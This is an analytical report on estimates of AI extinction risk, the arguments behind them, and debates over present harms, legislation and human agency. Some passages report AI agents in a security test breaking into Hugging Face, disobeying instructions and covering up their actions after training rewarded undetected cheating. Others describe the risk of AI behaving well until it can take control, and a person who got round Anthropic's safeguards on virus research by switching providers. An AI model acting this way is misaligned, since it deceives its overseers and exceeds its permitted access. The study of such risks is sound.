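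The highest figures come from people who work on AI. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving thinks there is about an even chance that everyone will die because of AI systems smarter than people. He worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and was then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, gave an estimate on social media in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Two more estimates come from Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, in EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026), and from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

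| Who gave the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI kills at least 10% of people | By 2100 | 2.1% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | About 3% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
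| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | Next ten years | One in three |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | No deadline | About 50% |
| Williams | Human extinction | Next three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

These figures are hard to compare because they cover different events and periods. The tournament experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade if spread evenly over the years to 2100, so Hubinger's figure is at least 25 times as high, not three times. Williams's figure applies only if nobody intervenes. One of Hanania's readers points out that some low estimates surely allow for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology. If a minister decided against restrictions because of such an estimate, one of the reasons the estimate was low would no longer hold.

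### What the figures are evidence of

Anyone can check forecasts of a 30% chance of rain by counting how often it rained on the days they covered. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so a figure of 10% reflects how convincing someone finds the arguments rather than a frequency. Sometimes it mostly reflects that the person doesn't know. According to Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, Irving used to give a range of 10% to 90% because he couldn't narrow it further, but then decided that the honest thing to do was state the middle.

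The answers also depend on the wording and on who replies. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among the researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. People who go to a talk on existential risk are often worried about it already. The 10% who answer a survey may be too, although AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies.

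Agreement among estimates is weak evidence unless people made them independently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI language models to the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models were trained on text that probably included the published surveys, so their answers may just repeat the survey results. Human researchers also read one another's estimates, so their answers aren't fully independent either.

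The estimates still carry some information. Many people who know the technology well have thought about the danger and can't dismiss it, which isn't true of most imaginable disasters. It also seems that evidence could reduce their disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. The speakers differed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about present facts. For instance, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. But one podcast's guests may not be typical, and there may be no evidence on whether people could recover until a failure happens.

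Forecasts of smaller AI disasters could be checked sooner, and the results may provide evidence about larger ones. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI forecasters predict losses from AI that range from a thousand deaths to a tenth of the world's population. The forecasters give AI less than a 0.5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Checking forecasts of smaller losses would give little warning, though, if a capable AI system behaved well until it was strong enough to take control.

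Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of existential risk. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated the past 18 months of progress by more than AI experts did. Anyone whose estimate of the risk is low because they think powerful AI is far away therefore has a reason to raise it, though the finding doesn't show that superforecasters underestimate the danger itself.

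Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a minister trusts the superforecasters and Irving equally, and treats 0.38% and 50% as estimates of the same event. The plain average is 25%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 1 to 262 and 1 to 1. The result is about 1 to 16, or 6%. Both methods are reasonable, but a policy that makes sense only at 25% would be justified under the first and not the second.

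### A panel on 24 risks

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks, including discrimination, fraud, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. For risks within their expertise, panel members estimated how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years.

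If companies and governments took no new measures against AI risks, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18% for the centralisation of power. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, five risks stayed above 10%. Three were at 12% (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11% (inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power).

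The panel's threshold for "catastrophic" was far below extinction. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and a single hurricane can cost $100 billion. The 2022 tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, and Saeri and colleagues report that the tournament's estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The different definitions probably explain much of the gap between those estimates and the panel's 21.5%.

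The results therefore support concern about many risks, not existential ones in particular. Environmental harm and unemployment are among the five risks that the panel thought would stay above 10% even with measures, but few people expect either to end humanity. Misaligned AI, the risk people most often connect with extinction, is not among the five, because the panel thought measures would reduce it to 9%. A few of the outcomes the panel had in mind, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship, would be existential catastrophes, but the ratings don't separate them from the rest.

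The percentages are also rough. Someone with no idea how bad a harm would be, who spread their belief evenly over the five severity levels, would put 20% on the worst. The panel gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with measures in place, so the format may have raised some of the numbers. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks probably overlap, so combining the 18 figures would not show that some catastrophe is nearly certain. They also left "pragmatic" measures undefined, so experts may have pictured different policies. Still, they say many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable.

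### Gaps in the argument for extinction

An estimate of extinction risk is only as good as the argument behind it. Carlsmith's version of the best-known argument has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it will become feasible to build powerful AI systems that act on goals of their own; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) aligning them will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned systems will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe.

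Multiplying the probabilities of the claims helps explain why the estimates differ so much. If each claim has an 89% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 50% chance. At 68% per claim, the conclusion has a 10% chance, and at 56%, a 3% chance. People who differ only moderately about each claim can therefore end up as far apart as Irving and the tournament's experts. Other routes to extinction, such as terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, would add to these totals.

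The usual argument that AI systems with many different goals will seek power is that power helps with almost any goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replies that this conflates power being useful to many agents with those agents actually pursuing it. He adds that the argument needs the much stronger claim that they would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

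One answer is that a misaligned AI system wouldn't have such scruples. Thorstad points out that a system could be misaligned just by caring slightly too much about green tea. The argument works only if the system cares so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that it would accept disempowering everyone. The known failures are much milder. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it gave the correct moral reasons for refusing.

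A model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of what an agent will do when it is stuck on a hard task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Two writers in Breakthrough Journal explain that training had rewarded undetected cheating, and that the agents disobeyed instructions and covered up what they did. The same agents could probably have explained why hacking is wrong. The incident supports the claim that AI agents will sometimes seek access and resources that people have denied them, but cheating on a test is still far from taking control of the world.

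Thorstad's criticism also shows less than it may seem to, because a claim that nobody has proved can still be fairly likely. Suppose he persuades someone who gave every claim an 89% probability to lower the one about power to 30%. Their estimate of the probability of catastrophe falls from 50% to 17%. The criticism should make people less confident that catastrophe is likely, but it doesn't make the risk negligible.

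The two writers in Breakthrough Journal, long sceptical of predictions of environmental disaster, object to "seemingly precise" numbers and to the focus on extinction. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but found it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing powerful greenhouse gases. They point out that an AI system able to take over that much industry could presumably make more warheads. They also note that the alarming incidents happened while developers were testing their models' limits. That is partly reassuring, but Hugging Face was a real company outside the test, and developers run such tests on models they may later release.

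Anyone who treats 10% as a measurement can fairly be accused of inventing precision, though Irving explicitly disclaims it. But a government still has to judge the risk, even if it doesn't use a number. If it spends nothing on a danger, it is acting as if the danger's probability, or the chance of reducing it, were close to zero, and it has no better evidence for that than Irving has for 50%.

### A lower bar for worse outcomes

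In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He says sceptics often apply the wrong standard, and criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as "fearmongering". Price says sceptics would need to be confident that the risk is extremely small to justify ignoring it, and that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to know that.

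Price argues that the burden of proof should depend on which error would do more harm. A hospital emergency room admits many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. A criminal court accepts the opposite error, acquitting some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones. Missing a real threat to humanity would be the worst mistake of all, so he puts the burden of proof on those who want to set the concern aside.

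Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI. He replies that people who manage risks often have to rely on experts' imprecise judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The second objection is that anyone could stop any project by inventing a large enough disaster. Price accepts that this would be a problem for tiny probabilities, but says the ones people give for AI are far from tiny. He also relies on the warning coming from qualified people, which protects against fanaticism only if someone can tell who is qualified.

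The principle covers only what we may ignore, so it is weaker than it first sounds. An emergency room can tolerate many false alarms because an examination is quick and carries little risk. Surgeons need much better evidence before they open someone's chest, even though the disease is equally deadly. Price goes further and suggests that a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI might be the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. A risk that small can be reason enough to take a danger seriously, but using it as the limit on what companies may do would probably amount to a ban, because nobody could show that an advanced AI system met it.

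### How much evidence each response needs

Rough numbers show which decisions depend on the disputed probability. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented. The last column shows the lowest extinction risk at which each measure would be worth its cost to the United States.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth the cost if the risk is above |
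|---|---|---|---|
| Research and monitoring | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% |
| Safety tests and better security | $33 billion | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| A short halt to development | $3.3 trillion | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| A long halt to development | $33 trillion | 1 in 5 | 5% |

Research and safety tests would be worth their cost even at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a government could adopt them without deciding which experts to believe. The short halt would not be worth its cost at 0.38%, but it would be at the tournament experts' 3%. The long halt would be worth it only at a probability closer to the AI researchers' median, which overstates the relevant risk because it includes disempowerment without deaths.

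Investigating a possible disaster is justified if qualified people have described a plausible way it could happen and nobody has convincingly ruled it out. The danger from AI meets that standard, and Portfolio reports that about 72% of the researchers in the 2024 survey wanted more safety research. Investigation can also improve the probability estimates, for instance by testing whether AI agents hide what they are doing when they detect no monitoring.

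Cheap precautions can be justified by some evidence that they work, even without much confidence about which disaster they will prevent. For example, protecting an AI model from theft makes it harder for criminals to use it in cyberattacks or to develop weapons. Even if extinction from AI turns out to be impossible, the protection will have reduced some of the other risks that worried Saeri and colleagues' panel.

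A measure with heavy costs needs much stronger evidence, and much of that evidence has to be about the measure's effects. If the short halt mostly moved the work to other countries and removed only 1% of the risk, it would be worth its cost only if the risk were above 10%. If it handed the lead to less careful developers, it could raise the risk, and a higher estimate of the danger would then be a reason against it. Concern about the danger also doesn't settle what to do. When AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one.

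Irving thinks the main disagreements won't be resolved until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause in AI development now. If he is right about the timing, a government that waits for proof will act too late. A pause that expires after a year unless lawmakers renew it needs less evidence than a permanent one, because lawmakers can let it lapse if it turns out to be a mistake.

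## Present harms and the charge of distraction

Money and attention that a government devotes to preventing extinction can't also go to helping people whom AI is already harming. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a mostly Chinese group of researchers and companies, describes many such harms. Since April 2025, criminals have used AI-generated voices to pose as senior American officials and get at people's accounts and money. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely announced that a candidate had withdrawn. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the news in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025. The count for 2026 passed 4,600 in the first eight months, though some of the rise may come from heavier news coverage.

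Job losses are harder to attribute to AI. In South Korea, employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. The Bank of Korea, which produced the figures, could not separate the effect of AI from other changes in hiring.

### Claims of justice

Someone rejected by a biased hiring system has suffered a wrong and is owed redress, which gives her a stronger complaint than misfortune alone would. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights. They also object that expected-value calculations leave out dignity and justice because these are hard to quantify.

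Contractualism, a moral theory best known from the work of T. M. Scanlon, offers a reason why such claims might not add up across people. It holds that a policy is wrong if it rests on a principle that someone could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so a million trivial complaints never combine into a serious one. Under this theory, for example, a government could not leave one person in agony to spare a million commuters a minute's delay.

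Policy A, which cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, does badly by this standard. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth about $100 to each person. A pensioner who loses $5,000 to a voice-cloning scam has a much stronger claim, and each of the 100,000 people whom policy B saves from certain death has a stronger claim still. The standard would favour policy B even if it saved only one person. That is hard to accept, because the same reasoning would let a government drop most of its road safety programme to pay for one patient's treatment.

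However, people alive now are also exposed to the risk of extinction, and they too have claims. A programme that cut the risk by a whole percentage point would be worth about $100,000 to each of them. That is more than most victims of fraud lose, so the strongest individual claim might favour preventing extinction, even without adding claims together. Someone about to be sent to prison because of a faulty AI system would still have a stronger claim. Contractualism therefore favours whoever has most at stake and gives no general priority to present harms. The answer depends on how large the risk is, how much of it a policy removes, and whether we judge a programme as a whole or one small step at a time. The last question also complicates thresholds for negligible risks.

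Extinction risk can also be a matter of justice because AI companies impose it on people without their consent. Those people can object even if nothing goes wrong, just as a family can object to a neighbour who stores explosives in the cellar.

Many claims of justice can be met without drawing on the budget for preventing extinction. A bank must treat loan applicants fairly no matter how much the government spends on AI safety. But enforcing such claims takes inspectors and courts, which cost money, and giving rights claims lexical priority would cause the same problem as giving it to survival. The argument made by Loi and colleagues requires only that a rights violation count for more than an ordinary loss of the same size.

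### Urgency and attention

In reply to the Center for AI Safety's statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They thought most of the signatories expected runaway AI to need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They said existing systems were already doing concentrated harm, which people could act against at once. They doubted that a society that avoids the hard work of addressing present risks would deal well with future ones. They also argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do most of what people fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner.

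The critics' premise that existential risk is distant is weaker than it was in 2023. Gopal's *Taming 'unsupervised children'* recounts how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned in September 2026. Coxon claimed that people building superintelligence there "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". They may be wrong, but the danger they have in mind is near.

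Later events have given more support to the point about rogue humans. Gopal describes someone who used AI in research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked the requests, the person took them to a competitor. Such incidents change which dangers a government should prepare for first, but there is still reason to prevent catastrophe, since an engineered pathogen could also threaten humanity's survival.

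Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, accepts that people should worry about an AI apocalypse. But he told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that the focus on it leaves little room to discuss the many other things he expects to happen. He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers rather than replace them, and more discussion of benefits such as AI tutors and better health care.

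Loi and colleagues object that the debate treats superintelligence as inevitable, so people ask how to align it instead of asking which systems they want and who should build them. Lazar and colleagues similarly ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants such systems at all. This is a fair criticism of companies that present their plans as inevitable, but it doesn't apply to people like Irving, who want to pause development because they are worried about extinction.

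### What the charge of distraction claims

Critics made the charge of distraction soon after the statement appeared. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects several examples. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

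These critics make different claims about cause and effect. Talk of extinction might make the public care less about present harms, take up legislators' time, draw away money and talented people, or lead to rules that favour large companies. Each claim could be true while the others are false, and the only good experiments are about public concern.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would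 matter, and in the third, they rated all three. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

Reading about existential threats made people more likely to think AI could cause them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

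This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but it doesn't answer Mollick. Participants could rate every risk as a serious concern, but a newspaper can fit only a few stories on its front page. They also read five items in one sitting, and months of coverage might affect them differently. Neither of the two experiments that measured impact can rule out a drop of a few tenths of a point.

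Extinction may not attract much public attention anyway. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper advises people who want structural limits on AI to campaign on everyday concerns, so as to make AI a bigger political issue and create demand for those limits. If this works, public concern about present harms will also help prevent extreme ones.

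### Time in parliaments

Distraction is more plausible among legislators than among the public, because legislators have less attention to spare. Loi and colleagues point to a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In 2022 the fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to a powerful office, but not that Heinrich neglected other harms as a result.

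Concern about extinction doesn't seem to have crowded present harms out of government policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. American states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade group's count reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

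Some laws on present harms have been weakened for reasons other than concern about extinction. In 2024 Colorado passed a law to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and it came under pressure from opponents of regulation. The AI company xAI and the US Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker one before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

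Bills on catastrophic risk would have to compete with other AI bills for time on the House floor, which could run short. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that it covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, worker training and safety rules for the largest models. The sponsors split it up so that several committees could work at once. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, while the FRONTIER Act, which deals with catastrophic risk, went to another committee. By mid-September, none had reached the floor. No study has estimated what legislators would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

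### Money and talent

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. This spending took money away from work on present harms only if some of it would otherwise have gone to that work. A donor chiefly worried about human survival might instead have spent it on preventing pandemics.

Organisations that work on present harms also kept raising money after the extinction statement. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its 2021 grant. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for public-interest work on AI. Foundations take months to decide on grants, though, so these sums rule out a sudden collapse in funding but not a slow shift.

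In *The Flood*, published in July 2026, Leicht expected employees of AI companies to become very rich when their employers went public, and many of them to spend money on AI safety politics. He fears a backlash if too much money flows through too few organisations. High-profile industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. If safety money had the same effect, people harmed by AI now would also lose candidates' attention, even if the campaigns said little about extinction.

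The evidence on talent is thinner. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* cites a review of 383 papers on AI safety up to November 2023, very few of which dealt with extinction. Most published safety research seems to have been about more ordinary failures. But the review leaves out unpublished work inside companies, and it ends just as interest in extinction was growing. Nobody has shown what the researchers who now work on extreme risks would have worked on instead.

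### Whether the rules favour large companies

Lazar and colleagues wrote, without giving data, that industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". Loi and colleagues add that worrying about extinction is convenient for an AI company, because its profits continue if its AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Rules on bias or copyright, by contrast, could cost it money next year.

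Some proposals do fit the suspicion. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. Gopal notes that he coupled this with sanctions on chip sales and a crackdown on unauthorised distillation, which is training a model on a rival's outputs. Both measures would hold back competitors. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, wants many people to have access to powerful AI and thinks that keeping a few models under tight control would itself concentrate power. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could pose a material risk of extinction, so his position depends partly on a low estimate of that risk.

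The bills mostly aim at large developers. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and companies that only use other firms' tools would have the lightest duties. But a growing competitor would still face new costs when it crossed the threshold. The companies' reactions are mixed. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits, but the trade group CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill. There seems to be no study of whether safety rules of this kind have helped large AI companies at the expense of small ones.

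### Priorities in Europe and Africa

The debate over extinction has been most prominent in the United States and Britain, and officials elsewhere often focus first on other problems. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, researchers and campaigners in two rounds in mid-2024. When asked about risks to democratic societies, 55% of respondents were especially concerned about concentrated power, 46% about disinformation, 41% about discrimination by algorithms and 32% about economic disruption. Several said that near- and medium-term risks worried them more than existential risk did.

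Only 22 people answered the first round, so the gap between 55% and 41% is about three people. Ojanen and colleagues had invited 203, and those who replied may have cared more about regulation than those who did not. The respondents also did not reject work on advanced AI, since they ranked safety evaluations of advanced models second among the priorities for governance, after fair and transparent AI systems. One respondent thought that talk of safety was too narrow but might make international cooperation possible.

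African governments put development first. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) reviews the AI strategies of thirteen countries, along with 35 speeches and other public statements by African governments and the African Union. All thirteen strategies strongly emphasised economic development. Six (those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia) gave little attention to safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's gave it a great deal.

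When the documents discuss safety, they mostly cover disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They rarely mention concentrated power or the dangers of much more capable systems. But the documents may not reflect what governments do. Ethiopia's strategy discusses safety a fair amount, while its leaders' speeches present AI almost entirely as an opportunity.

One explanation is that safety is a luxury for countries that still lack reliable electricity. Iluobe and Selvan think this is incomplete, because many of the harms are already occurring. During Kenya's 2022 election, for example, altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also suspect that large technology companies influence what governments consider important.

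Marginal priority is another possible explanation. A government whose country builds no frontier models can do little by itself to make them safer, so its next million dollars may well do more good in clinics or schools. But its citizens would also die in a global catastrophe, so it makes sense for the government to spend little on extinction risk at home while demanding a say in the rules for American and Chinese developers. Iluobe and Selvan find few commitments to such international coordination in the documents.

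### Measures that serve both goals

Many measures would reduce both present harms and extreme risks. Utah's HB 286, a 2026 Republican bill, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 15 days. It would also have required developers of popular chatbots that children might use to publish child-protection plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". Combining the goals can widen a bill's support, but it also gives opponents more to object to.

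Its author, Doug Fiefia, has suggested another way to reduce the competition. At a debate in December 2026, he proposed that states handle child safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fifty state legislatures and Congress could then work at the same time. The trade group's head, Matt Schruers, objected that differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses.

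Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the 2023 reply to the extinction statement, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor favour resilience, which broadly means making society better able to withstand and recover from attacks and failures, whatever their cause. Hospitals that can keep working when their computers fail, for example, are safer from both ordinary criminals and rogue AI agents. According to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* similarly argues that researchers can reduce existential risk by working on pressing problems, without making extinction a global priority.

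Resilience is worth building even for people who think extinction very unlikely, because it also protects against pandemics and cyberattacks. But it works best against disasters people can recover from, and would help much less against an AI system that had taken permanent control. According to the critical essay, AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. If that is right, a government that relied on resilience alone would be badly unprepared, though one that halted all development would have made a large sacrifice for nothing if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

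### Triage by urgency and consequence

Some choices remain even after a government has adopted every measure that serves both goals. Sætra and Danaher suggest borrowing the methods companies use for ordinary risks. A chemical firm, for example, prepares for both a spill next week and the long-term decline of its business, and matches its effort to the size of each risk. Sætra and Danaher place AI risks on a grid of likelihood and impact, with extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. A government could then decide whether to reduce each risk, stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it for now.

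The grid makes assumptions visible but can't show whether they are correct. Someone who, like Irving, thinks extinction is about as likely as not would put it in a different square. Sætra and Danaher also accept that some critics will refuse the exercise. The linguist Emily Bender, for instance, has said that people worried about extinction are not natural allies of those working on present harms.

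The World Internet Conference's report sorts situations by urgency instead of likelihood. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene, while the consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Urgency | Possible consequences | Main response | Example |
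|---|---|---|---|
| High | Fairly local | Contain the harm quickly and help the victims | Fraud with cloned voices |
| Lower | Widespread, building up slowly | Monitor for years and adjust early | Fewer jobs for young workers |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Test before release and keep the means to shut the system down | A model that could help to make a pathogen |
| Lower | Local and easy to correct | Routine checks | A shop's chatbot that gives wrong prices |

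An advantage of this scheme is that it matches each problem to a different kind of work, so police and banks can pursue fraud while specialists test new models. It also explains why a danger with no victims yet may need action first, because fraud victims can be compensated afterwards but an irreversible disaster has to be prevented.

The report sets no numerical thresholds, however, and much depends on how urgent officials judge a risk to be. It recommends particular caution about advances that could lead to superintelligence. An official who thought superintelligence was fifty years away might choose long-term monitoring, with no tests before release. The scheme also has no rule for dividing a budget when the fraud team and the testers need the same engineers.

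### A bargain over state laws

The Great American AI Act is a real case of the goals competing for the same resource. The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but not how people use them. Trahan's office said the ban would affect a Californian law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. These laws help artists find out whether a company used their work and help viewers recognise fakes. In exchange, as Leicht describes it, Congress would pass a national version of the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI.

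Bargaining power was the scarce resource in this deal. Companies had long wanted relief from state laws, and Congress could grant it only once. If Congress used that relief to win support for rules on catastrophic risk, it could not use it again to get a national law against discrimination by AI systems.

The dispute over a bipartisan draft bill to preempt state AI laws for three years did not divide neatly between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms. The draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". In June, 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the preemption, warning that companies would use it to get state laws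 struck down in court.

The sponsors have since reduced the conflict. The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would bar new state duties on developers in only three areas (risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting), and it would preserve general laws and state rules that protect children. In November, Trahan proposed also letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. That would restore much of what the June draft gave up, but companies would get less of the single national rulebook they wanted. If companies withdraw their support, the rules on catastrophic risk may lose the votes that the original bargain was supposed to secure.

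## Human agency as a goal beside survival

People could survive the arrival of advanced AI and live comfortably, yet have no say over what happens to them. Anyone who thinks something would be missing from such a future values human agency, which is people's ability, individually and together, to make and later reverse the decisions that shape their lives.

### Personal and collective agency

Personal agency is a person's control over her own life. She has it over her work, for instance, if she has real alternatives, understands them well enough to choose, and her choice affects how her life goes. Collective agency is a people's ability to govern itself and correct its mistakes. Voters or their representatives must be able to change the laws, remove those in charge and undo failed policies.

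People can have control over their own lives without having a say in how their society is run, or the reverse. Under a mild colonial governor, they might choose their own jobs, spouses and religion but have no influence on the law. In a democracy, a majority can forbid a minority to practise its religion, even though the minority can vote. But losing one kind of agency can weaken the other. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models, argues that as AI displaces people from the economy and culture, they will have fewer ways to express their values through those systems.

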